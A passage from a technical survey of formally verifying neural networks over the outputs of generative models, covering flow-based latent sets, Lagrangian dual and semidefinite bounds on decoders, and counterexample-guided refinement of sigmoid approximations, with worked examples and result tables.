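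The probability q is defined under the model, so the share of real images inside the set may differ from it. To check, one can run images held out of training backwards through the flow and count how many land inside the set. If the share differs from q, one can adjust r until they match. This check is easier than measuring the recall of the taxiing generator, which required a search for the best latent vector for each picture. It is also more meaningful, because a flow can produce every possible image exactly, so the proof covers any held-out image that lands inside the set.

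For a flow trained on handwritten zeros, Abu Zaid and colleagues found that the share of real digits inside the sets never differed from the stated share by more than 3.75 percentage points, which is small enough to be chance. Not all the other digits met their criterion. The flow clearly failed a second test, which checked whether the encodings were spread evenly in all directions. They conclude that the sets contain about the right share of real digits but also include areas where no real digits lie. These areas make a proof harder to obtain, and a counterexample from one of them may not be a realistic digit.

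In 2024, solvers already tended to return points at the corners of the latent set, where the images often looked wrong, even in the set for the most typical 1%. In 100 dimensions with Laplace coordinates, the set for q = 0.5 has r ≈ 100. A typical latent vector near its surface has 100 coordinates with an average size of about 1, but a corner has one coordinate of size 100 and 99 zeros. The density is the same at both, yet almost no training image has an encoding near a corner.

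Abu Zaid and colleagues reduced the problem by giving the sum of the absolute values of the latent coordinates a log-normal distribution with a median of 2.7, regardless of the number of dimensions. This puts the corners much closer to the rest of the latent vectors. On the full set of handwritten digits, the model also fitted the data better with this distribution than with Laplace or normal latent vectors, so using flat-sided sets did not reduce accuracy there.

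### What VeriFlow has proved so far

The 2024 experiments used digits reduced to 10 × 10 pixels. One property required a classifier to be confident whenever it recognised a 7 or an 8. The counterexamples were noise without the flow but looked like a 7 and an 8 with it. Abu Zaid and colleagues note that autoencoders give similar pictures, so this test does not show an advantage from the flow's exact densities.

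They then proved that classifiers with up to 15 layers classify as a zero every image generated from part of the top 1% set. Marabou, a complete solver, and ERAN, which they ran with zonotopes, both finished within seconds, although Marabou was up to 70 times slower. The gap widened on larger latent sets, and Marabou reached its 200-second limit on one that ERAN handled in 20 milliseconds. They gave neither tool the full top 1% set, because its diamond shape is not a zonotope in three or more dimensions.

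The 2026 experiment used full-size digits of 28 × 28 pixels and tested a more ambitious property. For every zero in the flow's set, a classifier must give the same answer on that zero and on every image within ε of it. One proof of this kind can replace separate robustness proofs for many individual images. With ε = 0.001, Marabou needed 3.7 seconds, about as long as checking 170 images one at a time with Marabou or 160 with α,β-CROWN. With ε = 0.1 the property is false, and a single search for a violation took about as long as checking 23 images individually with Marabou or 7 with α,β-CROWN. The test data contain about 1,000 images of each digit, so a single check could save considerable time.

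However, Marabou behaved erratically when the specification combined several networks. Abu Zaid and colleagues therefore replaced the intended set with a small box containing less than 1% of it, and they acknowledge that the running times may be optimistic. The experiment shows that one proof can replace many, but not that a verifier can cover, say, the most typical half of all zeros. The task was also easy, since the classifier had only two layers and an ε of 0.001 is about a quarter of one grey level.

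### The price in realism

A constant determinant limits the distributions that a flow can represent. The latent set for any q is connected, and a continuous map keeps it connected, so the model's typical images always form one connected set. Real sevens may form two separate groups, with and without a crossbar. The flow then has to include at least some images between the two groups in its typical set. Training a separate flow for each digit, as Abu Zaid and colleagues did, avoids this problem between digits but not between two styles of the same digit.

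On every dataset tested, VeriFlow fitted the held-out data better than MACow, an earlier flow that also has a constant determinant, often by a wide margin. But since both models have this restriction, the comparison does not measure how much the restriction worsens the fit.

VeriFlow's result on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, converts to about 5.9 bits per colour value. Storing each value without a model takes 8 bits. As a rough comparison, the result for Glow, a less restricted flow from 2018 whose coupling layers also multiply by a factor computed from the input, is about 3.35 bits. Part of this gap must come from scale, because Abu Zaid and colleagues trained their models on a laptop. Still, *On Uniformly Scaling Flows* reports that flows with variable scaling have largely replaced those like NICE in anomaly detection. A piecewise-linear verifier cannot handle multiplication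 by a factor computed from the input, so Hanspal and Lomuscio had to replace the factor with a constant when they tried coupling layers in their encoder.

The trade-off may be worthwhile on small images of a single class, because the proof is exact and one can directly check what share of real images it covers. On larger images, the flow loses the main practical benefit of a generator, its small latent space. The ApproxLine experiments used an autoencoder with 32 latent variables to represent 64 × 64-pixel colour photographs of faces, whereas a flow would need 12,288.

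## Bounding decoders with duality and semidefinite programming

Two studies from DeepMind bounded a decoder's outputs with methods that do not, in principle, need piecewise-linear layers. Both use Lagrangian duality, which replaces a hard maximisation with a family of easier ones, each of which gives an upper bound on the original maximum. The earlier study, *Verification of deep probabilistic models* (Dvijotham, Garnelo and colleagues, 2018), also bounds the chance that a decoder violates a requirement when the latent vector comes from a Gaussian distribution, whereas ApproxLine's percentages cover only latent vectors along a line.

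### A probability instead of a worst case

A Gaussian latent variable can take any value, even one ten standard deviations from the mean. Such a draw practically never happens, but the decoder may return meaningless output for it. A requirement that must hold for every latent vector therefore fails for almost any decoder, and the failure is weak evidence about the outputs users will see. The taxiing study and Toledo and colleagues avoided this problem by limiting each latent variable to a fixed range, so their proofs do not cover the rest of the distribution.

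Dvijotham and colleagues keep the whole distribution and allow a small chance of failure. Their decoder f takes a condition x and a latent vector z, whose entries are independent standard normal variables. The property is

P( cᵀf(x, z) + d ≥ 0 ) ≤ ε for every x in X

The vector c and the number d define a violation. For a decoder with one output, setting c = 1 and d = −a requires the output to stay below a with probability at least 1 − ε. The probability is over z alone, and the proof must cover every condition x in X.

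The same form can express that the output rises with x. One runs the decoder on two conditions x₁ < x₂ with the same z, and counts f(x₁, z) − f(x₂, z) ≥ 0 as a violation. (There has to be some distance between the two conditions. At x₁ = x₂ the difference is exactly zero, which the formula counts as a violation.)

Sampling z many times would only estimate the probability for one condition, and X usually contains infinitely many.

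### Deriving the bound

A decoder with one hidden layer is enough to show the argument. Let t be the inputs to the hidden neurons and h the activation function, and let c absorb the weights of the output layer:

t = Wx + Vz + b
r = cᵀh(t) + d

A violation occurs when r ≥ 0.

1. Restrict z to a box. X is a box too, so interval arithmetic gives a lower and an upper limit for each tᵢ.
2. Choose any vector λ, whose entries are the Lagrange multipliers, and add λᵀ(Wx + Vz + b − t) to r. This term is zero for the real network, so r doesn't change.
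3. Now let x and t vary independently within their limits, as if the first equation no longer tied them together. The maximum can only rise, so

r ≤ ν₀ᵀz + g, with ν₀ = Vᵀλ and
g = d + λᵀb + max over x of λᵀWx + Σᵢ max over tᵢ of (cᵢh(tᵢ) − λᵢtᵢ)

The maximum over t has split into separate problems with one variable each. The latent vector z appears only in ν₀ᵀz, so the bound is linear in z. A weighted sum of independent normal variables is itself normal, so ν₀ᵀz is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation ‖ν₀‖, the length of ν₀. The probability that ν₀ᵀz + g is at least zero is therefore the probability that a standard normal variable is at least −g/‖ν₀‖, which is ½erfc(−g/(√2‖ν₀‖)), where erfc is the complementary error function.

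The bound on r holds only inside the box, so the last step counts every draw outside it as a violation:

P(violation) ≤ ½erfc(−g/(√2‖ν₀‖)) + P(z outside the box)

Suppose g = −3‖ν₀‖ and the box spans −4 to 4 in each of two latent variables. The first term is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds 3, about 0.00135. The probability that at least one latent variable falls outside its range is about 0.00013. The probability of a violation is therefore at most the sum of the two, about 0.0015.

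With 100 latent variables, the probability that at least one falls outside the same ±4 range would be 0.0063. Widening the range to ±5 reduces this to 0.00006, but a wider box also loosens the limits on t and may raise g. The program therefore adjusts the box and λ together by gradient descent. This search may not find the best values, but the bound is valid for any λ and any box. The same method works for deeper decoders, with one vector of multipliers for each layer.

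The argument proves slightly more than the property requires. Since g does not depend on x, any latent vector z in the box with ν₀ᵀz + g < 0 is safe for every condition x in X.

### What the bound does with a sigmoid

The underlying dual comes from *A Dual Approach to Scalable Verification of Deep Networks* by Dvijotham, Stanforth and colleagues (2018), who applied it to ordinary classifiers. They solved the one-variable problems in closed form for ReLU, sigmoid and tanh. For a sigmoid, the maximum of σ(t) − λt lies either at an end of the range or at a point where the curve has slope λ. Since σ′ = σ(1 − σ), solving a quadratic equation in σ(t) gives any such point.

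Take the simplest possible decoder, which outputs σ(z) for a single latent variable z, and ask how likely the output is to reach 0.95. With λ = 0.0475, the quadratic equation gives σ(t) = 0.05 or 0.95, so t is about −2.94 or 2.94. Comparing these points with the ends of the range from −4 to 4 shows that the maximum is 0.810, at t = 2.94. Therefore

σ(z) ≤ 0.0475z + 0.810

throughout the range. This line touches the sigmoid at exactly the height of 0.95. The bound on the probability is 0.00162 for the line plus 0.00006 for the draws outside the range, or 0.00168, while the true probability is 0.00162. The proof needs no splitting, because the line only has to be accurate where the curve crosses the threshold.

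A network with many neurons will not give such tight results. *Improved Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification via Lagrangian Decomposition* (2021) explains that for ReLU networks the dual is equivalent to a convex relaxation, and that later work extended this to any activation function that acts on each neuron separately. Duality is a convenient way to compute such a bound, but it still has the weakness of convex sets, which contain the average of any two images the decoder can produce.

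The dual gave nearly tight results on image classifiers with sigmoid and tanh activations, for pixel changes of up to two of the 255 grey levels and with 300 seconds for each problem. This is some evidence that the dual works on smooth networks, although the networks tested were not decoders.

### The neural process test

Dvijotham and colleagues tested the probabilistic bound on a neural process, a model that generates functions instead of images. The user supplies context points, each an input paired with the function's value there. *Three Costs of Amortizing Gaussian Process Inference with Neural Processes* (2026) describes an architecture in which an encoder processes each point separately and combines the results into one vector. In that architecture, a second network uses this vector to compute the mean and covariance of a Gaussian latent variable, and the decoder takes a latent vector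 and a new input x and predicts the function's value at x. *Neural Processes* (2018) explains that each draw of the latent variable determines a whole function.

The training functions were cumulative distribution functions of beta distributions. Such a function gives the probability that a random quantity is at most x, so it never decreases and stays between 0 and 1. The decoder had three hidden layers of 64 ReLUs each. After training, the model received context points from a new function. Dvijotham and colleagues then moved a window of width 0.02 along the x-axis. At each position, they looked for the smallest upper bound a and the largest lower bound b on the output that each held with probability at least 0.99 for every x in the window.

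Both limits rose with x and generally behaved as a cumulative distribution function should. This is encouraging but doesn't prove that the generated functions rise, because a function can dip and still stay between two rising limits. The formulation for pairs of inputs would test this directly, but the published plot shows only the limits on single outputs.

These results give a weaker guarantee for a whole function than for a single window. Fifty windows cover the range from 0 to 1, and up to 1% of the latent draws may exceed the upper limit in each. If different draws fail in different windows, up to half of all generated functions could exceed the limit somewhere. Setting ε = 0.0002 in each window would guarantee that at most 1% do so, but the limits would be wider. The proof also holds for only one set of context points, because a new set changes the mean and covariance of the latent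 variable.

The theory covers sigmoid and tanh, but the test used only ReLUs, so it doesn't show how tight the bound is on a smooth decoder. Dvijotham and colleagues also didn't report running times or the number of latent variables. They left conditional autoencoders and adversarially trained generators to future work.

Later research on probabilistic properties mostly took other approaches. Berrada, Dathathri and colleagues (2021), in *Make Sure You're Unsure*, replaced the linear terms λᵢtᵢ with more general functions of a layer's activations. The best such functions would make the bound exact for properties of an average over the outputs, but finding them is intractable in general, so the paper used simple families of functions. They tested the method on classifiers with random weights or random dropout. On one digit classifier, it raised the share of test images with a robustness proof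 from 60.2% to 74.6%. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) instead combines linear bounds with splitting, so it can keep tightening a probability bound that is too loose.

### Reconstruction error as a quadratic property

Dathathri, Dvijotham and colleagues (2020) returned to the worst case in *Enabling certification of verification-agnostic networks via memory-efficient semidefinite programming*, but only over a small box around the encoding of one image. A verification-agnostic network is one that was not trained to be easy to verify.

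They asked whether a variational autoencoder still reconstructs a handwritten digit x when its latent vector changes slightly. With D for the decoder, and μ(x) and σ(x) again for the encoder's outputs, the property is

‖x − D(z)‖² ≤ τ whenever |zᵢ − μᵢ(x)| ≤ δ·σᵢ(x) for every i

The threshold τ was 40.97, the median squared distance from each digit image to the nearest image of a different digit. This limit is fairly generous because, for half of the images, a real image of another digit lies within it. A proof therefore does not guarantee that the decoded image still shows the right digit.

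A verifier that uses linear bounds can bound the squared distance by bounding each pixel separately, squaring each pixel's largest error and adding the squares. This bound can be loose, because the pixels may never reach their largest errors together. For example, suppose a decoder outputs two pixels, t and 1 − t, for t between 0 and 1, and both pixels of the original are 0. Each pixel can be wrong by 1, so the separate bounds add up to 2. The true squared distance is t² + (1 − t)², which never exceeds 1.

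Treating t² as a separate variable, T, solves this problem. Because t lies between 0 and 1, t(t − 1) is never positive, so T ≤ t. The error equals 2T − 2t + 1, so it is at most 1, which is the exact maximum.

### The semidefinite relaxation

A semidefinite relaxation does this for the whole network. It first describes every layer with constraints that are at most quadratic. For a ReLU with input t and output y, these are

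y ≥ 0, y ≥ t, y(y − t) ≤ 0

The first two constraints make y at least as large as both 0 and t, and the third then forces y to equal one of them. The limits l and u on an activation a, found earlier by bound propagation, become the constraint (a − l)(a − u) ≤ 0.

The next step collects all the activations in a vector and introduces a new variable for every product of two of them, including the squares. The objective and all the constraints are linear in these variables. The difficulty is making the new variables behave like actual products, which always form a matrix of rank one with no negative eigenvalues. The rank condition is not convex, so the relaxation drops it and keeps the eigenvalue condition, which is convex.

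For a single ReLU with an input between −1 and 1, the semidefinite relaxation is no tighter than the upper line that CROWN uses. Its advantage comes from including the products of different neurons' values, which depend on how the neurons vary together. Relaxing each neuron separately loses this information.

The drawback is the size of the matrix, which holds about n² pairwise products for a network with n activations. Standard interior-point solvers need memory that grows with n⁴. Dathathri and colleagues estimate that a network with 10,000 activations would need about 10 petabytes.

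### A solver that never stores the matrix

Their solver, SDP-FO, avoids the large matrix by working with the dual problem. As in the 2018 method, it adds the constraints to the objective with multipliers λ. The result is a quadratic function of the activations. Let v be the list of all n activations, rescaled to lie between −1 and 1, with an extra 1 at the front. The function then has the form

k + ½vᵀMv

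where the number k and the matrix M depend on λ. To bound it, the solver looks for non-negative numbers κᵢ such that the matrix diag(κ) − M has no negative eigenvalue. In that case

vᵀMv ≤ Σ κᵢvᵢ² ≤ Σ κᵢ

since no vᵢ² exceeds 1, and k + ½Σκᵢ is an upper bound on the reconstruction error. If the smallest eigenvalue is negative, say −e, adding e to every κᵢ repairs the problem. Any choice of λ and κ can therefore yield a valid bound, and the solver can stop whenever the bound is good enough.

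Each step needs the smallest eigenvalue and its eigenvector. The Lanczos algorithm estimates both by multiplying the matrix by a series of vectors, and automatic differentiation can compute each product with a few forward and backward passes through the network. Memory use then grows only linearly with the number of activations.

The Lanczos estimate may miss the most negative eigenvalue, which would make the bound too low and the proof unsound. Small errors matter because the repair applies to all n + 1 entries of κ. With 10,000 activations, an eigenvalue of −0.001 adds 5 to the bound, about an eighth of τ. Dathathri and colleagues therefore computed the final bound with an exact eigenvalue routine. This took about 2 hours for the decoder, compared with 0.2 seconds for Lanczos.

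### Results on the digit decoder

The decoder had one fully connected layer and two transposed convolutions, with about 10,000 activations in total. For 100 images and a range of values of δ, Dathathri and colleagues compared bounds on the share of images with the property. SDP-FO and interval arithmetic each gave a lower bound, and an attack that searched for bad latent vectors gave an upper bound.

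Up to δ = 0.1, SDP-FO proved the property for a share of images close to the upper bound from the attack, so the relaxation lost very little. The share proved by interval arithmetic fell to half of the images at a δ of roughly 0.01, while SDP-FO's share did not fall that far until roughly 0.5.

This fiftyfold difference is relative to the crudest of the standard methods. A comparison with linear bounds such as CROWN's would have been more informative, but the decoder experiment did not include one. Dathathri and colleagues did compare SDP-FO with a linear-programming relaxation on classifiers, and also found a large difference. For one convolutional digit classifier, the linear program proved robustness for 0.4% of test images, and SDP-FO for 87.8%.

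Even at δ = 0.5, the box contains very few of the latent vectors drawn from the encoder's distribution. The encoder's last layer has 16 outputs, presumably a mean and a standard deviation for each of eight latent variables. If so, all eight variables fall within half a standard deviation of their means in only about one of every 2,200 random draws. A box containing 95% of the draws would need to extend to about 2.7 standard deviations. So the proofs show that the decoder is stable close to the mean, but they don't give a useful probability statement of the 2018 kind.

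### Which activations the decoder used

Dathathri and colleagues list the decoder's layers but do not name its activation functions. The hidden layers most likely use ReLU, since it is the only activation for which they write out the constraints, and they use it in their convolutional classifiers. The worked example in the code's documentation, jax_verify's *SDP Verification*, is also a ReLU classifier. The output layer is unlikely to use a sigmoid, because the decoder returns the mean of a Gaussian distribution, which can be any real number. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about smooth decoders.

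The method does extend to them. The solver accepts any problem with a quadratic objective and quadratic constraints, and *Safety Verification and Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks via Quadratic Constraints* (2019) derives such constraints for sigmoid and tanh from limits on their slopes. The slope of a sigmoid, for instance, is never negative and never exceeds ¼. Its output y at an input t therefore satisfies

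(y − ½)(y − ½ − t/4) ≤ 0

which keeps y between ½ and ½ + t/4. At t = 2 this allows any value from 0.5 to 1, although the true value is 0.88. Further constraints on pairs of neurons can narrow the range. But the quadratic constraints for a ReLU describe the function exactly, so all the looseness comes from the later relaxation, whereas the constraints for a sigmoid are already loose before it.

### What limited the size

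Memory was no longer the main obstacle, but Dathathri and colleagues found that the bounds became looser as networks grew. They tested two adversarially trained classifiers of small colour images. The share of images that withstood an attack exceeded the share that SDP-FO could prove robust by about 14 percentage points in the network with 10,000 activations and 31 points in the one with 20,000.

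On a small network, SDP-FO can be compared with an interior-point solver that finds the exact optimum of the same relaxation. SDP-FO's bound was on average 0.10 looser than the optimum, while the gap between the optimum and the best attack averaged 0.80. A tighter relaxation would therefore help more than a better solver. Better initial bounds on the activations can tighten the relaxation. On that network, starting from CROWN's bounds instead of interval arithmetic increased the share of images with a proof from 83.0% to 91.2%, close to the attack's upper bound of 93.4%. The decoder experiment started from interval arithmetic, so better initial bounds could probably improve its results too.

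The proofs are also slow. Each decoder proof took up to 7 hours on one graphics processor, so 100 images at a single value of δ could take up to 700 hours. With ten times as many activations, the matrix for the exact eigenvalue computation at the end would occupy about 80 gigabytes, and the computation would take roughly a thousand times as long. Dathathri and colleagues suggest replacing this computation with a bound on the Lanczos error that holds with high probability, which would make the proof probabilistic. Another option is to give up on verification-agnostic networks and train the autoencoder so that quickly computed bounds are tight.

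## Refining the sigmoid output layer by counterexample

Wu and colleagues kept the sigmoid at the generator's output and still used a verifier that accepts only piecewise-linear constraints. Their method starts with a rough piecewise-linear approximation of each sigmoid and refines it only where a failed proof shows that it is too rough. They used it to check whether image classifiers' outputs stay the same under changes such as fog and shear (slanting the image sideways).

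### Learning a change from pairs of images

The sets S(x) from the first section, which contain the altered versions of an image x, come from *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning* (Wong and Kolter, 2020). Wong and Kolter wanted to train classifiers to withstand changes that no formula describes, such as a change in lighting. Their method needs pairs made up of an image x and an altered version x̃ of the same scene.

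A conditional variational autoencoder is trained on these pairs to learn the change. Its encoder takes both images and returns a distribution of latent vectors that encode the difference between them. A prior network takes only x and returns the mean μ(x) and standard deviation σ(x) of the latent vectors expected for x. Training minimises both the decoder G's error in reproducing x̃ from x and a latent vector, and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much the encoder's distribution differs from the prior network's. As before, the radius δ of S(x) is measured in multiples of σ(x).

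Wong and Kolter trained one such model on photographs of about a thousand scenes under 25 lighting conditions, and another on CIFAR-10 images with 12 kinds of artificial corruption. They then trained a CIFAR-10 classifier on the most harmful images an attack could find in these sets. When they attacked it within a radius of 3.9, it classified 66.1% of the test images correctly, compared with 37.2% for a classifier trained directly on the corrupted images. These attack results don't prove that the classifier is robust, and the certificates Wong and Kolter computed separately hold only with high probability.

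### What the theorem guarantees

The sets are useful for verification only if they contain close approximations of the real altered images. Wong and Kolter prove that they do if training has gone well, in the following sense. Take one pair (x, x̃). Let D be an upper limit on the decoder's average squared error when the latent vector comes from the encoder's distribution, and let K/2 be an upper limit on the KL divergence. Choose a share s between 0 and 1, and let r be the radius of the ball that contains that share of a standard normal distribution. Then there is a latent vector z with

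‖z‖ ≤ B·r + √K and ‖G(x, μ(x) + z·σ(x)) − x̃‖² ≤ D/s

where B is a number that approaches 1 as the KL divergence approaches zero.

The proof starts with the latent vectors around the encoder's mean that make up a share s of its distribution. If all of them had a squared error above D/s, the average squared error would be above D, so at least one has a squared error of at most D/s. The bound on the KL divergence keeps the encoder's mean and spread close to the prior network's, which limits how far this vector can be from μ(x).

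A second theorem bounds the average error over the whole set, with a factor that grows exponentially with the limits on the KL divergence. Neither theorem rules out unrealistic images. Wong and Kolter give the example of an error function with a tall, very narrow spike. The function's average is close to zero, but its maximum can be arbitrarily large.

The first theorem also applies only to pairs that meet its conditions. Wu and colleagues describe it as covering any real pair once the population loss is small, but a model with a small average loss can still reproduce individual pairs badly.

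### The refinement loop

The verification loop works on the combined network f∘G, which has the sigmoids in the middle. It has four steps:

1. Enclose each sigmoid between two straight lines, using DeepPoly or CROWN. Keep the ReLUs exact.
2. Ask Marabou to prove the property for this relaxed network. If it succeeds, the property holds and the loop ends.
3. If it fails, Marabou returns a counterexample with a value for every variable in the network. For each sigmoid, compare the output q in the counterexample with the true output σ(p), where p is the input in the counterexample. (Here σ is the sigmoid, not a standard deviation.) If they agree for every sigmoid, the counterexample is real and the loop ends.
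4. Otherwise, add a tighter bound to some of the sigmoids that disagree, and return to step 2.

This scheme, called counterexample-guided abstraction refinement, dates from 2000. Solvers for general mathematical formulas already used a version of it for functions such as the exponential. *Satisfiability Modulo Transcendental Functions via Incremental Linearization* (2018) describes a loop that rules out spurious solutions by adding tangents and secants. The solvers MathSAT and cvc5 implement this approach, according to *MCSAT Modulo Transcendental Arithmetics* (2026). Wu and colleagues worked out suitable bounds for S-shaped activations and combined the loop with a neural network verifier.

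The new bound consists of two line segments that meet on the curve at t = p:

h(t) = σ(p) + β(t − p) for t ≤ p
h(t) = σ(p) + γ(t − p) for t > p

If the spurious point (p, q) is below the curve, the loop adds the constraint y ≥ h(t) on the sigmoid's output y. If the point is above the curve, it adds y ≤ h(t).

For example, suppose a sigmoid's input lies between 0 and 4. The initial lower line is the chord from (0, 0.5) to (4, 0.982), which has a height of only 0.62 at t = 1. Marabou can therefore return the point (1, 0.65), although the true output is σ(1) = 0.731. The new bound replaces the chord with two shorter ones that meet at (1, 0.731):

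β = (0.731 − 0.5)/1 = 0.231
γ = (0.982 − 0.731)/3 = 0.084

At t = 1, the new bound requires an output of at least 0.731, which excludes the spurious point. It doesn't exclude any true output, because the sigmoid curves downwards for positive inputs and so lies above all its chords there. The bound also improves the approximation elsewhere, reducing the largest gap between the curve and the lower bound from 0.141 to 0.069.

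No single straight line could have excluded this point. The point lies between the curve and one of its chords, so any line that stays below the whole curve also stays below the point. The tangent at t = 1 would be enough to exclude a spurious point above the curve there. If the input range includes zero, where the curvature changes direction, the slopes come from other combinations of tangents and secants. The formulas for two of these cases don't always give the tightest slope, and Wu and colleagues note that a search could improve on them.

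Every bound with a bend makes the problem harder for Marabou, which may have to consider t ≤ p and t > p separately, as it does with a ReLU. The loop therefore adds at most 30 bounds in the first round and doubles this limit in each later round. A single bound is enough to exclude the counterexample, but adding too few at a time would require more rounds.

The best limit depends on the problem. On ten digit problems, starting with a limit of 10 bounds and raising it by half each round solved all ten, while starting at 50 and raising it at the same rate solved seven. On ten CIFAR-10 problems, every setting solved nine or ten.

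### Soundness, progress and termination

The loop is sound because every bound it adds holds for the real sigmoid, so the relaxed network still allows every input-output pair of the real one. Each round also makes progress by permanently excluding the counterexample that Marabou just returned.

Neither fact guarantees that the loop ends. There are infinitely many possible counterexamples, and Marabou could return a new one in every round, each slightly closer to the curve than the last.

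With exact arithmetic and unlimited time, the loop ends if the classifier's margin is positive throughout the latent region. If it ran forever, infinitely many of the returned points would cluster around some point. The added bounds touch the sigmoid curve and are never steep, so the clustered points would approach the curve. In the limit, they would give a latent vector whose true margin is zero or less, which contradicts the assumption that the margin is positive everywhere. This argument requires the cap on new bounds to keep growing, so that the loop can eventually refine every sigmoid that disagrees. If the smallest margin is exactly zero, the loop may run forever, just as branch and bound may on a smooth network.

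False properties cause a different problem. In step 3, q and σ(p) will almost never agree exactly, because the sigmoid of a number stored on a computer is almost always irrational. A working program has to either accept a small difference or run the latent vector through the real network and check the classifier's output. *Satisfiability Modulo Transcendental Functions via Incremental Linearization* notes the same difficulty with its own check, and its loop can also stop when it runs out of time or another resource. Wu and colleagues stopped after 20 minutes.

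### How much refinement gained

The main experiment measured the largest radius δ that each method could certify. For each of the first 100 test images that the classifier got right, Wu and colleagues increased δ in steps of 0.02 until the method could no longer certify it. They tested six combinations of generator and classifier on sheared handwritten digits and four on CIFAR-10 images with fog. The table shows one combination for each dataset. "Branch and bound" means that Marabou could split the ReLUs but kept the two initial lines around each sigmoid.

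| Method | Digits, shear: mean radius | Mean time | CIFAR-10, fog: mean radius | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear bounds alone | 0.104 | Not reported | 0.219 | Not reported |
| Branch and bound | 0.139 | 7.8 s | 0.273 | 33.5 s |
| Branch and bound with refinement | 0.157 | 84.1 s | 0.287 | 140.8 s |

In both cases, splitting the ReLUs helped more than refining the sigmoids. Refinement added 0.018 to the average radius for shear and 0.014 for fog, less than one step of the search. Over all ten combinations, it increased the radius by about 5% to 13%. The gain is consistent but small, and the proofs took several times as long. (The times are for each method's own largest radius, so the refined proofs were also of slightly harder problems.)

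It is unclear how much room for improvement was left. An attack that looked for the smallest radius with a real counterexample would have given an upper limit, but the comparison does not include one.

Wu and colleagues also tried an eager method, which gives every sigmoid a finer approximation from the start, with upper and lower bounds of two or three segments each. On the digit combination in the table, both versions reached an average radius of 0.137, compared with 0.157 for refinement and 0.139 for branch and bound with plain straight lines. With two segments, the eager method did worse than plain branch and bound on five of the six digit combinations. Using three segments instead of two increased the radius on only one combination. The burden of handling extra cases in Marabou evidently outweighed the benefit of the added precision.

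Refinement made a larger difference on classifiers that use sigmoids in their hidden layers. Here the property was robustness to ordinary pixel noise, and the starting point was PRIMA, a method that relaxes several neurons together and usually gives tighter bounds than DeepPoly. Refinement increased the number of images with a proof on all four classifiers:

| Classifier | PRIMA: proofs | Mean time | PRIMA with refinement: proofs | Mean time |
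|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 layers of 100 neurons | 52 | 106.5 s | 65 | 119.5 s |
| 9 layers of 100 neurons | 57 | 136.0 s | 96 | 323.7 s |
| 6 layers of 200 neurons | 65 | 197.9 s | 75 | 260.7 s |
| Small convolutional network | 56 | 100.5 s | 63 | 157.8 s |

The largest gain was on the nine-layer classifier, probably because errors in the sigmoid bounds can build up from layer to layer, so refinement has more error to correct in a deep sigmoid network than in a generator with one sigmoid layer.

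On 35 sigmoid problems from the 2021 verification competition, however, α,β-CROWN alone proved 29. Running PRIMA with refinement on the rest proved only one more.

### Shear, fog and other changes

Wu and colleagues then tested ten kinds of change at fixed radii, again on 100 correctly classified images each. The table shows how many images they could certify within 20 minutes for six of the ten kinds.

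| Change | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.2 | δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, brightness | 99 | 96 | 89 |
| Digits, scale | 95 | 84 | 3 |
| Digits, shear | 76 | 4 | 0 |
| Digits, rotation | 51 | 11 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10, fog | 84 | 64 | 11 |
| CIFAR-10, blur | 100 | 99 | 94 |

The number of images verified for shear drops from 76 to 4 when the radius doubles. Some of the other 96 may have real counterexamples, and the verifier may have run out of time on others. The published counts don't separate the two cases.

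Wu and colleagues suggest that such results could show developers which changes a classifier handles worst. But each kind of change has its own generator and its own σ(x), so a radius of 0.2 may allow a large shear and only a slight change in brightness. Comparing the rows would require converting each radius into a physical quantity, such as the range of angles it covers.

### Four ways of training the classifier

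The last experiment compared four training methods on sheared digits:

- Ordinary training minimises the average error on the unaltered digits.
- Invariant risk minimisation looks for features that predict the label equally well under different conditions.
- Adversarial training uses digits with the most harmful pixel noise that an attack can find, here up to 0.3 per pixel.
- Model-based training uses a learned model of the change to find harmful altered images, and trains on those.

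The table's second column gives the accuracy on digits that the generator sheared. The certified shares are for 500 correctly classified digits.

| Training method | Accuracy, sheared digits | Certified, δ = 0.05 | Certified, δ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 71.6% | 73.2% | 62.4% |
| Invariant risk minimisation | 78.7% | 91.4% | 37.0% |
| Adversarial | 79.5% | 91.0% | 73.8% |
| Model-based | 96.5% | 97.2% | 86.6% |

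All four classifiers were at least 97% accurate on the original digits, so model-based training gained its advantage on sheared digits with very little loss of accuracy on the originals. It was the only method designed for shear. Since both its training and the test rely on learned models of shear, the comparison may overstate its advantage on real slanted handwriting.

Invariant risk minimisation and adversarial training gave nearly the same accuracy on sheared digits, but the certified shares at δ = 0.1 were 37.0% and 73.8% respectively. Wu and colleagues conclude that accuracy is a poor guide to robustness. They are probably right, although part of the gap in certified shares could arise because one network is harder to verify.

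The 62.4% for ordinary training is hard to reconcile with the 76 of 100 in the previous test. Both tests used the same network architectures, change and radius, and the property was easier this time because it required only that the classifier not switch to one particular wrong digit. The tests may have used different time limits or separately trained classifiers.

### How much of the change a proof covers

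The certified radii are small compared with those in the theorem. For generators with eight latent variables and s = ½, the ball in the theorem has a radius r of 2.71, and the theorem guarantees a good latent vector only within about that distance or a larger one. Marabou accepts only linear constraints, so the certified set was presumably a box in which each latent variable ranges from −δ to δ. At δ = 0.157, even the corners of this box are only 0.44 from the centre. The theorem therefore does not show that the certified sets contain any real sheared digits.

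A random draw from the prior network's distribution would fall inside such a box about once in 17 million times. This figure probably makes the sets look smaller than they are, because shear has only one parameter and the model may encode it in a single latent variable, leaving the others with little effect on the image. In that case, the box would cover roughly an eighth of the model's distribution over shears.

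Wong and Kolter chose the radius more directly, by encoding held-out pairs and measuring how far each encoding was from the prior network's mean. For their CIFAR-10 model, a quarter of the encodings were within 2.7, half within 3.9 and three quarters within 10.2. These distances don't transfer directly to the fog generator, because they come from a different model with more kinds of corruption, but the same measurement on the fog generator would show how much real variation a radius of 0.287 covers.

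The centre of the set also matters. The training digits had shear strengths between 0.2 and 1.0, so the image at the centre probably has a typical amount of shear. A proof at a small radius then covers digits with about that much shear, and may not cover the original upright digit.

These changes are also less "real-world" than the term suggests, because Wu and colleagues produced all of them with image-processing code. Formulas for shear, rotation, brightness and contrast already exist. The experiments are a fair test of the verification method, but they don't show that a generator can learn a change that nobody can program. The lighting photographs of Wong and Kolter are better evidence of that, although no one has yet used them in a deterministic proof of this kind.

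### How far this lifts the restriction

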